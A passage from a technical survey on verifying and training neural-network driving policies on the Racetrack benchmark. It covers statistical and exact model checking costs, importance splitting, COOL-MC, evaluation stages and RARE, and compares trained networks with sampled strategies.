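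The study enlarges the model only by refining the tracks, which keep the same bends in the same order, and the network still receives 15 numbers. A model with traffic or a fuel gauge would have more variables, and the study does not show how well a network would learn to handle them or how much longer each step would take. Training also took more episodes on the larger tracks. The networks examined had trained for 5,000 to 25,000 episodes at N = 1 and for 30,000 to 45,000 at N = 2.

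### Why half-trained networks take longest to analyse

With a method that adapts to the results, the number of runs depends on the success probability p. The standard deviation of an estimate from n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n), and under a normal approximation the estimate lies within 1.96 standard deviations of p with a probability of 95%. Setting this distance to 0.01 gives

n ≈ 1.96² · p(1 − p) / 0.01² = 38,416 · p(1 − p).

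A cell needs about 9,600 runs when p = 0.5, 1,825 when p = 0.05, and 380 when p = 0.01. The formula is symmetric, so a success probability of 0.99 also needs 380 runs. The adaptive rule in the second section requires almost twice as many runs as this approximation, but the number varies with p in the same way.

The group measured the average analysis time per cell at several stages of training and found that it first rose and then fell, which they call an easy-hard-easy pattern. A network with little training crashes in nearly every run, so its success probability is close to 0, while a well-trained network nearly always reaches the goal. Partway through training, some runs from the same cell succeed and others crash, so the analysis needs many more runs to estimate the proportion that succeed. Early networks also take less time to analyze because a car that crashes quickly needs only a few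 steps per run.

The same effect appears within a single map. At N = 3, the group compared a good network with a bad one, cell by cell:

- Near the start line, the bad network rarely reached the goal, and it was much cheaper to analyse than the good one.
- In the first bend, the bad network sometimes succeeded and sometimes crashed. In places, it took more than ten times as long to analyse as the good one.
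- Closer to the goal, the difference gradually shrank, except in the last bend, where the bad network often failed.

The formula gives ratios of this size for plausible probabilities. If the bad network succeeds in 2% of runs near the start line and the good one in 90%, the bad network needs about 750 runs per cell and the good one about 3,460. If their success rates in the first bend are 50% and 98%, the bad network needs about 9,600 runs per cell and the good one about 750.

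A network's average return is a poor guide to how much effort its analysis takes. Networks with 20% of the maximum return took much less effort than strongly trained ones, as expected, but networks with 50% took about as much, with more variation. One possible reason is that the same average can come from very different results across the cells. For example, a car might always reach the goal from half of the cells and never from the other half, which makes every cell easy to analyse, or it might reach the goal in half of the runs from every cell, which makes every cell as hard to analyse as possible.

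Whether a bad network is quick to analyze also depends on how it fails. A crash ends a run early, but a car that stands still may keep the simulation going until the limit of 10,000 steps. Such a run could take hundreds of times as long as a normal one, even though its outcome is certain after the first step. An analyst could avoid this by ending a run as soon as a car at rest selects (0, 0).

### A hand-coded driver and the time per network call

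Networks could slow the analysis by behaving so erratically that the estimates need too many runs, or by taking too long on each call. To test the first possibility, the group wrote a simple driver directly into the JANI model. It brakes when a wall is near and otherwise accelerates towards the goal. Its probability of reaching the goal was moderately lower than that of the best networks.

The hand-coded driver needed more runs than the trained network because it took more risks, which made its outcomes vary more. Gros and colleagues warn against reading too much into this result, since they tested only one hand-coded driver. The formula supports their caution, because both a better driver and a hopeless one would have needed fewer runs. The comparison shows that a neural network does not always take more runs to analyse than an ordinary program, but not that networks generally take fewer.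 The group left out a driver that accelerates at random because its goal probability was zero from most cells, which would have made the comparison meaningless.

Each network call took 1 to 4 milliseconds, and rebuilding the network at the start of the analysis took at most 6 milliseconds. The group considers this overhead negligible but does not report how long a step takes without the network. Over a run of 20 steps, the calls add 20 to 80 milliseconds. At that rate, a cell with a success probability of 0.5 takes 3 to 13 minutes of network time on one processor, and a cell with a probability of 0.99 takes 8 to 30 seconds.

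The 5,632 multiplications in one call should take a modern processor only a few microseconds, so most of the measured time probably goes to other work, such as preparing the inputs. If so, calls to a network several times as large might take only slightly longer, but the study did not vary network size.

### Estimating rare crashes

The analysis needs fewer runs when crash probabilities are low, but only because the error bound is absolute. An estimate accurate to within 0.01 cannot distinguish a crash probability of 0.001 from one of 0.009, even though the second means nine times as many crashes. This was a minor limitation for the networks in the acceptance test, since the Ring network crashed in more than half of its runs from significant parts of the track. It would matter a great deal for a network intended for a real vehicle.

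To compare small risks, an analyst needs an error bound that shrinks with the probability. For an error of at most 10% of p, the bound of 0.01 in the formula becomes 0.1p, and the number of runs becomes

n ≈ 384 · (1 − p) / p.

The following table applies this formula. The last column assumes 20 steps per run and 1 millisecond per network call.

| Crash probability | Runs for an error of at most 10% | Network time for one cell |
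|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7,300 | 2.4 minutes |
| 0.01 | 38,000 | 13 minutes |
| 0.001 | 384,000 | 2.1 hours |
| 0.0001 | 3.8 million | 21 hours |

Showing that a risk is small takes fewer runs than measuring it. If the crash probability were 0.0001 or higher, the chance of seeing no crash in 30,000 runs would be at most 5%. An engineer who sees none can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the crash probability is below 0.0001, provided the statistical method does not give a zero-width confidence interval when no run crashes.

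Importance splitting reduces the simulation needed to estimate the probability of a rare event by dividing the event into a sequence of more common ones. The analyst chooses an importance function, which assigns each state a number that should be higher the more likely a crash is from there. On Racetrack, it could combine the car's speed with its distance from the wall ahead. Thresholds on this number define a series of levels, the last of which is the crash itself. As *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) explains, the method estimates the probability of getting from each level to the next and multiplies the results. One version, Fixed Effort, starts new runs at each level from the states where earlier runs reached it. If there are four steps between levels, each with a probability of 0.1, the crash probability is 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. In the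 ideal case, estimating it to within 10% would take about 14,000 partial runs per step, or 55,000 in total, compared with 3.8 million complete runs without splitting.

The savings depend on the importance function, and *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) describes finding a good one as a well-known, difficult problem. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) derives the function automatically for models with random timers. A neural network makes the problem harder because its rare crashes may come from a few states where it chooses a strange action. An importance function based only on the track would not assign those states higher importance, so few of the extra runs would reach them.

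The statistical model checker modes offers importance splitting, but the Racetrack studies did not use it, and no published work appears to combine it with a neural policy in modes. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) deals with networks that make predictions rather than networks that control a car over many steps. The combination should work in principle, because the network chooses its action from the current state alone, so modes can copy a state and continue from it several times without storing anything else about the run.

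### Exact analysis with COOL-MC

Exact model checking takes no more computation when crashes are rare, because it computes probabilities from the model's transitions rather than waiting for crashes to occur. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) identifies the number of states as its main obstacle. The tool COOL-MC (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, *COOL-MC*, 2022) reduces that number by storing only the states that the network can reach. Gross is a different researcher from Gros and Groß, whose Racetrack studies appear in earlier sections.

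COOL-MC starts at the initial state and runs the network to get an action. It adds every state that this action can lead to, then repeats the procedure for each added state until it finds no new ones. This builds the induced Markov chain, which COOL-MC passes to the exact model checker Storm. Storm computes the probability on the whole chain, up to a small numerical error, as Gross (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*.

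The tool's developers tested it on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. In the taxi model, the network drives passengers to their destinations without running out of fuel. In Collision Avoidance, it avoids two moving obstacles on a grid.

| Model | States in the MDP | States under the network | Time to build | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 5 seconds | under 1 second |
| Collision Avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 52 minutes | 4 minutes |
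| Collision Avoidance, 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 65 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Collision Avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 110 minutes | failed |

The savings vary widely between models. The taxi network reaches only 3% of the states, but the network in Collision Avoidance reaches more than 90%, because the two obstacles move randomly and can reach every position whatever the network does. The chain contains all 10⁶ combinations of positions for the agent and obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. Restricting the model to the network's actions still reduced the number of transitions from 119 million to 29 million, which was enough for Storm to analyse the chain after running out of memory on the full MDP.

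Building the chain takes most of the time because the tool has to query the network for an action in every state. On the 10 × 10 grid, building took about 3 milliseconds per state. The 12 × 12 grid was the limit in these tests, where COOL-MC built a chain with almost 3 million states and 89 million transitions, but Storm failed to check it. More memory would raise this limit, but each extra row and column on such a grid adds many more states.

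Two later studies show how well the method can work when the network reaches few states. In one of them, *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) examined a network that plans maintenance for three bridges that share a budget. The full model has 156,579 states. The probability that a bridge fails within 20 years was 3.55%, and computing it took 51 seconds on a chain of 27,856 states. The probability that the budget ever runs out was 0.00000117, and computing it took 57 seconds on a chain of 27,033 states. Estimating the second probability to within 10% of its value by simulation would take about 330 million runs.

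The other study, also titled *COOL-MC* (2026), concerns a network that orders blood platelets for a hospital region. The network reached 5,209 of about 1.7 million states, and its probability of running out of platelets within 200 steps was 2.9%.

These results are exact only for the models. Gross made up most of the transition probabilities in the bridge study, so a budget risk of about one in a million is weak evidence about real bridges.

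### When exact analysis would suit Racetrack

Counting network calls gives a rough comparison of the two methods. Exact analysis needs one call for every state it stores, while simulation needs one for every step of every run. With a success probability of 0.9 and 20 steps per run, simulation needs about 3,460 runs, or 69,000 calls, for one Racetrack cell and about 35 million calls for a map with 500 free cells.

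A single exact analysis could cover the whole map, because the model checker computes a probability for every state in the chain. Gross and colleagues mapped these probabilities for Frozen Lake, the grid game with holes in the ice. The chain for the original Barto-big has at most a few million states, so building it would take fewer network calls than simulating every cell. Memory should not be an obstacle either. Once the network has chosen an acceleration, a Racetrack state has at most two successors, one if the acceleration works and one if the car slips, while states in the 10 × 10 Collision Avoidance model have about 29 successors on average. In the stress test, the exact model checker mcsta also handled the full MDP of Barto-big, with all nine accelerations in every state.

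Exact analysis therefore looks better for a complete map of the original track, and it would also resolve small differences between safe cells. The Racetrack studies do not include this comparison, so the actual times could differ from the estimate. They use simulation because it is intended to extend to larger models, whose whole state space may not fit in memory.

The choice is less clear at N = 5, where the full model has 150 million states, about 50 times as many as the largest chain that COOL-MC built in the 2022 tests. At 3 milliseconds per state, computing the network's action in every state would take more than five days on one processor. The car may reach only a small part of these states under the network's control, but nobody can know how many before building the chain. If the engineer needs a goal probability only for the cells on the start line, simulation is the safer choice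 because its memory use does not depend on the number of reachable states.

Simulation also has an advantage for networks that choose actions at random, because it draws only one action at each step, while exact analysis has to include every action with a positive probability. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, a small version of Collision Avoidance had 625 states and took 1.5 seconds to analyze when the network always chose its most likely action. With all possible actions included, it had 15,625 states and took 22 minutes. The collision probability within 100 steps was 0.84 both times. In another game, Crazy Climber, analyzing only the most likely action gave a collision probability of 0 when the true value was 1.

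The two tools also treat unavailable actions differently. COOL-MC replaces an unavailable action with the first available one in alphabetical order, while deep statistical model checking counts the run as stalled. This has no effect on Racetrack, but it could make the tools' results differ on other models.

### Testing the most important decisions first

An engineer who only needs to know where a network is safe may not have to examine all its decisions. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, propose a method that starts with the decisions that affect safety most. It requires the complete MDP, a safety property and a threshold, such as a 95% probability of avoiding a crash. The method then works as follows:

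1. For each state, compute the highest and the lowest probability of staying safe that any policy could achieve.
2. Mark a state as safe if its lowest probability meets the threshold, and as unsafe if its highest probability does not.
3. Rank the states by how much a single decision can change the highest probability that remains achievable afterwards.
4. Ask the network what it does in the highest-ranked states, and remove all other actions from those states in the model.
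5. Repeat the calculation with the reduced model until the two probabilities are close together in every state.

The braking example from the first section shows what the ranking measures. A car that cannot steer away is heading for a wall at three cells per step, with six free cells ahead and a slip probability of 20%. If it brakes now and at every later step, its chance of survival is 86%. If it accelerates now and brakes from then on, its chance is 10%. The state ranks high because this decision can change the chance of survival by 76 percentage points. A car at rest far from any wall scores close to zero because it can still stop safely whatever it does next.

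Each query to the network narrows the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities. The verdicts in step 2 are guaranteed for the model and can cover many states where the network has not been queried. If even the worst possible decisions in those states would meet the threshold, the network's actual decisions must meet it too.

Pranger and colleagues first tested the method on a small grid with lava and slippery tiles, which has 196 states. The method needed only 33 of the network's decisions to classify 145 states as safe and 51 as unsafe. When the researchers chose states at random instead, they had to query the network on almost all of them. On a drone model with 25,517 states, the ranking cut the total time from about 30 minutes to 4.5 minutes in one setting.

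A study of a skiing game with about 2.2 million states grouped similar states and tested 20% of each group. It marked a whole group as unsafe if the network failed in any tested state, and as safe otherwise. This reduced the number of tests by a factor of up to five, but groups marked as safe were no longer guaranteed to be safe, because the network might still fail in an untested state.

On Racetrack, this method could identify dangerous states at every speed, including many that a probability map for cars at rest leaves out. It saves network calls but not memory, because calculating the highest and lowest probabilities requires the full MDP. mcsta has already been used for such calculations on the original Barto-big. At N = 5, the full MDP has almost 150 million states with nine actions each, so it is much harder to store than the chain for a single network.

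## Using the estimates to steer training

In 2021, the Saarland group automated retraining on weak areas. Its method pauses training at regular intervals for "evaluation stages", which use deep statistical model checking to estimate how well the network drives from each part of the track. Later training then gives the weak parts more weight. The idea goes back to Meerkamp's master's thesis, *Deep Statistical Model Refinement* (2020), and *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023) extends it to more learning algorithms and a second benchmark.

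Evaluation stages address two faults of deep reinforcement learning. First, training maximises an average return, which can rise while the network fails in a few critical situations, as it did near the start of Barto-big. Second, the goal probability is too sparse a signal to train on directly, because an untrained car rarely reaches the goal on a large map. The discounted return works as a substitute, but it allows some crashes in exchange for speed.

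### How evaluation stages work

The procedure on Racetrack is as follows:

1. Divide the possible start states into regions and choose one representative state from each. Here every free cell is a region, represented by the car at rest on that cell.
2. Train as usual for 10,000 episodes.
3. Pause training and simulate the current network from each representative state. Give each region J a value E(J) between 0 and 1, which is either its goal probability or its return, rescaled to this range.
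4. Use these values to change how much weight each region has in training.
5. Train for another 10,000 episodes and go back to step 3. After ten evaluation stages, training ends with a total of 110,000 episodes.

There are two variants of step 4. Evaluation-based initial distribution (EID) changes where episodes start. If β(J) is the original probability of starting in region J, the new probability is

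p(J) = (1 − E(J) + c) · β(J) / Σ (1 − E(J′) + c) · β(J′), summed over all regions J′.

The constant c, which the group set to 0.2, ensures that some episodes still start in regions the network has mastered. The 2021 version did not have this constant. The group added it because it made training more stable and kept the network from forgetting what it had learned.

Evaluation-based prioritised replay (EPR) changes which stored steps the program learns from. Ordinary deep Q-learning draws all stored steps with equal probability. EPR records the region J in which each step's episode began, and draws the step with a probability proportional to (1 − E(J) + c)^α. The exponent α controls how strongly the probability depends on E(J), and the group set it to 1. Meerkamp had also tried weighting each step by the cell where it took place, but this often favoured steps of little use for learning.

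Suppose a track has three regions, A, B and C, and episodes are equally likely to start in each. An evaluation stage gives the goal probabilities shown in the second column.

| Region | Goal probability | Weight, 1 − E + 0.2 | Old share of starts | New share under EID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.25 | 33% | 16% |
| B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 33% | 25% |
| C | 0.25 | 0.95 | 33% | 59% |

About 5,900 of the next 10,000 episodes start in C, instead of 3,300. Without the constant, A's share would be 5%, and it would fall to zero once the network always reached the goal from A. Under EPR, episodes still start equally often in all three regions, but a stored step is 0.95/0.25 = 3.8 times as likely to be drawn if its episode began in C than if it began in A.

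EPR takes effect immediately because it changes the weights of all stored steps. EID affects only new episodes, and the memory in these experiments was large enough to keep all the old ones, so after the first 10,000 reweighted episodes, C would account for about 46% of the stored episodes, not 59%. However, EID collects new experience in the weak region, while EPR may replay the same few runs many times.

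Neither variant changes the reward, and the policy with the highest return is the same wherever episodes start. Evaluation stages can therefore raise the goal probability by correcting poor learning, but they cannot correct a reward that favours fast, risky routes.

### Results on Racetrack and MiniGrid

The 2023 experiments used Barto-big and two maps with dead ends, River and Maze. The slip probability was 10% on Maze and 50% on the other two maps. The second benchmark was MiniGrid, a library of grid worlds in which an agent turns left, turns right or moves one cell forward. In the version the group used, six obstacles moved at random, and hitting one of them or a wall ended the episode. Each region was one grid cell and included every direction the agent could face and every placement of the obstacles. Training took 40,000 episodes with three evaluation stages.

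The group added evaluation stages to three learning algorithms:

- deep Q-learning;
- dueling deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action;
- advantage actor-critic (A2C), which trains one network to choose actions and another to judge them. It stores no steps for replay, so only EID applies.

The baselines were the same algorithms without evaluation stages, and deep Q-learning with ordinary prioritised replay, which more often replays steps where the network's estimate was far off. All methods trained for the same number of episodes, and runs with the same random seed had identical first 10,000 episodes.

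Evaluation stages with weights calculated from the return reduced the variance of the return across the map by up to about 40% compared with the two deep Q-learning baselines. The effect was clearest on Maze, where the network improved most in the dead ends and the corners far from the goal. The average return also rose slightly.

The next table shows how the goal probability changed when the weights were based on goal probabilities. The difficult cells on Racetrack are dead ends. On MiniGrid, they are narrow passages and the cells farthest from the goal.

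| Task and base algorithm | Average over the map | Difficult cells |
|---|---|---|
| Maze and River, deep Q-learning | higher | higher, mostly by a larger margin |
| Barto-big, deep Q-learning | no gain | not reported |
| Maze, dueling | about the same | clearly higher |
| Barto-big, A2C | clearly higher | not reported |
| River, A2C | about the same | not reported |
| MiniGrid, deep Q-learning | higher | higher, by a larger margin |
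| MiniGrid, dueling | higher with EPR, slightly lower with EID | higher, especially with EPR |

A2C still performed far worse than the other algorithms, even where it improved. On Maze, it learned to reach the goal only from cells near the goal line. EID enlarged this area, but the network still failed on most of the map.

The group trained several networks with each method and reported the best result. The results therefore show what the methods can achieve, but not how often training a single network would bring a gain. Meerkamp's thesis is more informative on this point because it averages over ten random seeds. He trained one network for 10,000 episodes, then continued its training in different ways, repeating the analysis every 1,000 episodes. One method weighted the starts much like EID, but without the constant, and another weighted both the starts and the replay. The table gives the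 goal probabilities in per cent.

| Starting cells | Optimum | Ordinary training | Weighted starts | Weighted starts and replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barto-big, all | 98.9 | 95.8 | 95.7 | 95.9 |
| Barto-big, difficult | 97.1 | 90.3 | 90.8 | 91.1 |
| Ring, all | 98.2 | 93.2 | 93.4 | 93.3 |
| Ring, difficult | 96.5 | 87.8 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| Narrow Alley, all | 99.4 | 97.4 | 98.6 | 98.4 |
| Narrow Alley, difficult | 79.8 | 32.9 | 74.1 | 75.4 |

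On Barto-big and Ring, the gains in the difficult cells are small, closing less than a fifth of the gap to the optimum. The large gain is on Narrow Alley, a map that Meerkamp designed to test the method. Its zigzag shortcut requires the car to brake to a standstill after almost every cell. With a slip probability of 10%, even a perfect driver who starts in the middle must brake successfully five times to get out, which has a probability of only 0.9⁵, about 59%. The shortcut has few cells and runs from it are short, so ordinary training rarely used steps from it, and the network kept losing what it had learned there. Weighted starts more than doubled the goal probability in the shortcut, but the average over the whole map rose by only about one point.

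The layout of the other tracks helps explain the smaller gains. Meerkamp also found almost no difference on Barto-small, where most runs pass through the same stretch on their way to the goal, so the network practises that stretch wherever the episodes start. Evaluation stages are more useful when a difficult area is small and few routes lead through it.

### From low probability to regret

Meerkamp also noticed that the weights are flawed, because a low goal probability does not always mean that the network can improve. If a perfect driver reaches the goal from some cell in half of all runs, and the network already does as well, the method will keep sending episodes there. Regret, the gap between optimal and current performance, would be a better measure, but the optimum is usually unknown on larger maps.

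Another limitation is that evaluation stages need start states spread across most of the state space. If every race begins on the start line, there are few regions to choose from. Müller (2022) addressed this in a bachelor's thesis, *DSMC Evaluation Stages with Restart*. His program stores some of the states that the car visits and starts later episodes from them. It also adjusts how often it does this, so that the network keeps its ability to drive from the real start line.

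RARE, short for "regret and state restoration in evaluation-based deep reinforcement learning", combines restarts with an estimate of the regret. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, which follows a 2024 workshop version. It works as follows:

1. Choose a start state from the task's original start states or from an archive of visited states.
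2. Restore this state in the simulator, let the network drive from there, and use the stored steps to train it.
3. Add visited states to the archive if they seem useful for training. One test looks for states whose estimated value does not match the reward and the estimated value of the next state. Another looks for unfamiliar states by training a second network to predict the outputs of a fixed, random network. Its predictions are poor in states that it has rarely seen.
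4. After 10,000 episodes, reduce the archive to a fixed size, keeping states that differ from one another.
5. Use deep statistical model checking to evaluate every archived state and every original start state.
6. Estimate the regret in each of these states, update the weights and return to step 1.

Like evaluation stages, this method has two variants. RAREID uses the weights to choose start states, while RAREPR uses them to choose stored steps and starts half of its episodes from the archive. Both favour the original start states when the network performs badly from them, and shift weight to the archive as it improves.

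The estimated regret of a state s is

R̂(s) = E_best(s) − E(s),

where E(s) is the current value and E_best(s) is the highest value that any state close to s achieved in an earlier evaluation stage. Two states are close if their numerical descriptions are similar. If the program has not yet evaluated any state close to s, it sets E_best(s) to 1, which gives new states a high priority.

Suppose the network reaches the goal from a narrow passage with probability 0.55, and the best earlier value nearby was 0.58. From a cell before a bend, the probability is 0.70, and the best earlier value was 0.95. Evaluation stages would give more weight to the passage because its goal probability is lower, whereas RARE would give more weight to the bend because its estimated regret is 0.25, compared with 0.03 for the passage.

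The estimate compares the network only with its own past performance, so it is better at detecting skills the network has lost than skills it never had. If the network has reached the goal from some cell in 10% of runs at every stage, the estimated regret there is zero, even if a perfect driver would succeed in 95%. A minimum weight still keeps some training in such states, and a better result from a nearby state would raise the estimate.

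### How RARE performed

Gros and colleagues compared RARE with deep Q-learning, with and without prioritised replay, and with Go-Explore, which also restarts from visited states but favours the least visited ones. They measured performance from the original start states, which on Racetrack were the cells of the start line. On the map they used to illustrate the method, the goal probability was 0.50 for deep Q-learning, 0.65 for Go-Explore and 0.74 for RARE.

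Both variants of RARE also outperformed the other methods on Maze and on Hansen-bigger, a long track that alternates between straights and bends. On a version of River, RARE did about as well as deep Q-learning. On a MiniGrid task with moving obstacles and a door to open, which has about 3 · 10¹⁰ states, neither form of deep Q-learning found the goal. Go-Explore found it, but RARE performed clearly better.

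To test the regret estimate separately, the researchers extended Maze with a narrow alley from which even a perfect driver would often fail. Without the regret estimate, the program kept training heavily on the alley after the network had little left to learn there. With it, RAREID achieved a significantly higher return and goal probability.

The results are averages over several training runs, excluding runs in which the network never reached the goal. They therefore measure how well a network drives after successful training, but not how reliably training succeeds. A method that failed in half of its runs could have the same average as one that never failed.

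In the bachelor's thesis *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces*, Scherer (2025) tested RARE on tasks in which positions and actions vary continuously. Scherer combined it with two widely used learning algorithms, proximal policy optimisation and soft actor-critic, on simulated robots from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In the Circle task, RARE often increased the average probability of survival and the length of episodes, or made the results less variable. The benefit was clearest with the benchmark's original reward. In the Goal task, the results were promising but preliminary. Scherer concludes that RARE can make trained agents safer in continuous tasks, but that the improvement depends on the robot, the task, the reward and how well the baseline performs.

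### The cost of the stages and the need for resets

Evaluation stages can take longer than the training itself. On Meerkamp's Maze map, each stage used 738 runs from each of 606 cells, or 447,228 runs in total, for an error bound of 0.05. These runs took about 230 seconds, while 1,000 training episodes took about 40. Evaluating after every 1,000 episodes therefore made training take almost seven times as long.

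The later studies paused training only after every 10,000 episodes. At the same speeds, this would add 230 seconds to every 400 seconds of training. RARE reduces the work further by limiting the number of states in the archive, for example to 151 on Maze.

The comparisons give each method the same number of training episodes, but the evaluation stages take extra computing time. An engineer could use that time to run ordinary training for longer, or to train several networks and keep the best one. The experiments do not show whether evaluation stages would still produce better policies than these alternatives. On Narrow Alley they probably would, because the network kept forgetting the shortcut during ordinary training. On Barto-big, where evaluation stages improved the result by less than one point, it might be better to use the extra time to train with more random seeds.

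Both methods also need to put the agent in a chosen state, which is easy in a simulator but difficult with a real car. Gros and colleagues suggest training another policy to drive to the state if the environment cannot restore it directly. On a slippery road, such a policy might miss the state or crash on the way, and each evaluation stage would have to repeat the trip hundreds of times for every state. Even the simulator Safety Gymnasium did not let users restore states until Scherer modified it.

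Training on weak regions also means training where crashes are likely. Gros and colleagues call this "risk-confronting exploration" and contrast it with methods that avoid danger during training. This approach makes sense in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, but would be a poor way to train a physical car.

### Fresh runs for the final network

An estimate used to decide when to stop training is not a fair test of the resulting network. Suppose an engineer stops training as soon as the estimated goal probability from a critical cell reaches 90%, while the true probability remains at 88%. With 738 runs per analysis, each estimate has a 4% to 5% chance of reaching 90% by luck. Over 50 analyses, the chance that at least one does so is about 90%. The stopping rule therefore selects an estimate that is too high, even though that estimate may be within its error bound.

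The engineer can avoid this bias by freezing the network and testing it again with new random numbers. Meerkamp did this with 26,492 runs per cell, and the average goal probability was usually slightly lower than before. The average changes little because good and bad luck largely cancel out over hundreds of cells, but the estimate for a single cell can change more. The RARE study also tightened the error bound on the goal probability from 0.05 to 0.01 for its final evaluation.

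If the engineer tests several networks this way and keeps the best, the new estimates have also influenced the choice. The selected network needs another set of runs before its estimated goal probability can serve as an acceptance test.

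## Neural networks compared with sampled strategies

*The Modest State of Learning, Sampling, and Verifying Strategies* (Hartmanns and Klauck, 2022) uses six Racetrack maps to compare neural network training with two other ways of finding a policy, or strategy, for an MDP. Exact probabilistic model checking finds an optimal policy while computing the highest possible goal probability. Lightweight scheduler sampling simulates many random policies and keeps the best one.

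### How an integer can represent a strategy

A table that lists a strategy's action in every state can take up a lot of memory. Lightweight scheduler sampling replaces the table with a 32-bit integer σ and a hash function H, a fixed calculation that turns any string of bits into a number that looks random. When a run reaches a state s with k available actions, the program joins the bits of σ and s, computes the hash and selects action number

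H(σ.s) mod k + 1

from a fixed list. On Racetrack, k is 9. If the hash is 4,000,003, the remainder after division by 9 is 7, so the car takes the eighth acceleration. The same integer and state always give the same hash, so the car makes the same choice whenever it returns to that state. A different integer gives an unrelated set of choices.

The search for a good strategy works as follows:

1. Draw m integers at random.
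2. Divide a fixed number of simulation runs equally among the m strategies.
3. Discard the half with the lowest success rates, and divide the same number of new runs among the rest. Repeat until one strategy remains.
4. Simulate this strategy again, with new random numbers, to estimate its goal probability.

The program stores only the integers and their results, so its memory use does not depend on the number of states. The repeated halving, a simplified version of a method from *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2014), also greatly reduces the number of simulation runs. With a million strategies and a million runs per round, the search takes about 20 rounds, or 20 million runs, whereas estimating every strategy's goal probability to within 0.01 with the Okamoto bound would take 18 billion.

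The disadvantage is that each strategy gets only one run in the first round. A strategy that reaches the goal in 35% of runs has a 65% chance of failing that run, and the program may then discard it.

### The chance of sampling a good strategy

Suppose that a fraction g of all strategies is good. One random strategy is not good with probability 1 − g, so the chance that a sample of m strategies contains at least one good one is

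1 − (1 − g)^m.

For a 95% chance, m must be about 3/g. If one strategy in a million is good, the program needs about three million samples.

On a long track, g can be far smaller than that. Suppose the car must make ten decisions to reach the goal, and three of the nine accelerations are acceptable each time. A random strategy gets all ten right with probability (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. With 20 such decisions, the probability is (1/3)²⁰, or about 1 in 3.5 billion.

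| Strategies sampled | Chance of a good one, 10 decisions | Chance of a good one, 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 16% | 0.0003% |
| 100,000 | 82% | 0.003% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 0.03% |

There are only about 4.3 billion 32-bit integers, so even trying all of them would yield about one good strategy on the longer track. Slipping reduces g further because a good strategy must also choose well in the states the car reaches after a slip.

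### Results on six maps

Hartmanns and Klauck set the slip probability to 10% and always started the car from the same cell. Besides Barto-small and Barto-big, they used two reduced versions of Barto-big, Maze, which has narrow streets, and River-deadend-narrow, which is shaped like a river delta. The table shows the goal probability from each method, with the computing time in brackets. For the networks, it shows the result after the longest reported training time.

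| Map | Model states | Exact optimum | Trained network | Best of a million sampled strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barto-small | 44 million | 1.000 (6 minutes) | 0.981 (88 minutes) | 0.351 (4 minutes) |
| Barto-medium-small | 35 million | 0.999 (3 minutes) | 0.946 (14 hours) | 0.023 (11 minutes) |
| Barto-medium-large | 70 million | 1.000 (7 minutes) | 0.002 (19 hours) | 0.000 (12 minutes) |
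| Barto-big | 331 million | 1.000 (4.8 hours) | 0.000 (29 hours) | 0.000 (17 minutes) |
| Maze | 157 million | 0.968 (22 minutes) | 0.000 (15.5 hours) | 0.000 (11 minutes) |
| River-deadend-narrow | 176 million | 1.000 (26 minutes) | 0.984 (10 hours) | 0.609 (25 minutes) |

The paper's text gives the exact optimum for River-deadend-narrow as 0.984, but its table lists 1.000 as the optimum and 0.984 as the network's result. The text probably repeats the network's result by mistake.

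The state counts are also much higher than in the scaling study, where Barto-big had only millions of states, probably because the higher counts include intermediate steps of the collision check. One move apparently consists of several transitions of the model, since even a perfect driver on Barto-small cannot always reach the goal within 100 transitions, although the drive takes far fewer moves than that.

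The times are only roughly comparable because the methods ran on different computers. Exact checking used a two-core machine with 16 GB of memory, and sampling used one thread on a machine with 8 GB. Training ran on the most powerful machine, which had 16 cores and 124 GB, but without the graphics processors that usually speed it up.

Exact checking gave the best result on every map and took less time than training the networks, but its memory use was a weakness. The Barto-big model did not fit into 16 GB, so the exact model checker mcsta kept it on disk, which made the analysis much slower. Hartmanns and Klauck chose the maps to be small enough for exact checking, so the experiments did not cover models that are too large for it.

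Deep Q-learning produced good drivers on three maps but practically failed on the other three, largely because every training episode began at the same cell. In earlier studies, networks learned to drive on Barto-big and Maze when training episodes began at random cells.

Sampling was most useful on River-deadend-narrow, where a car can get fairly far by driving mostly straight ahead. In 11 seconds, one search of 10,000 sampled strategies found one with a goal probability of 0.483, while the network's goal probability was still zero after half an hour of training. However, two other samples of the same size produced only 0.111 and 0.007, so results from small samples depend heavily on luck. With a million strategies, the three results were between 0.587 and 0.609.

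On Barto-small, increasing the sample from one million to ten million strategies raised the best goal probability only from about 0.35 to 0.43, and the search took more than three hours. The program stopped each run after a fixed number of transitions, and raising this limit from 200 to 800 hardly changed the results.

The best sampled strategy was far worse on Barto-medium-small than on Barto-small, even though Barto-medium-small has fewer states. The number of states therefore does not explain where sampling fails. The R-shaped Barto-medium-small track requires more specific manoeuvres, so a smaller share of all strategies can complete it. Hartmanns and Klauck call this the "rare strategy problem".

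On the three maps where sampling found nothing, the networks also failed or reached the goal in only 0.2% of runs. Both methods depend on chance to find the goal, since deep Q-learning begins with random actions. Hartmanns and Klauck therefore suggest that sampling can indicate where learning will have trouble getting started. An engineer could run a ten-minute search before a day of training, and train with random starts if the search finds nothing. Six maps are too few to show how reliable this test is.

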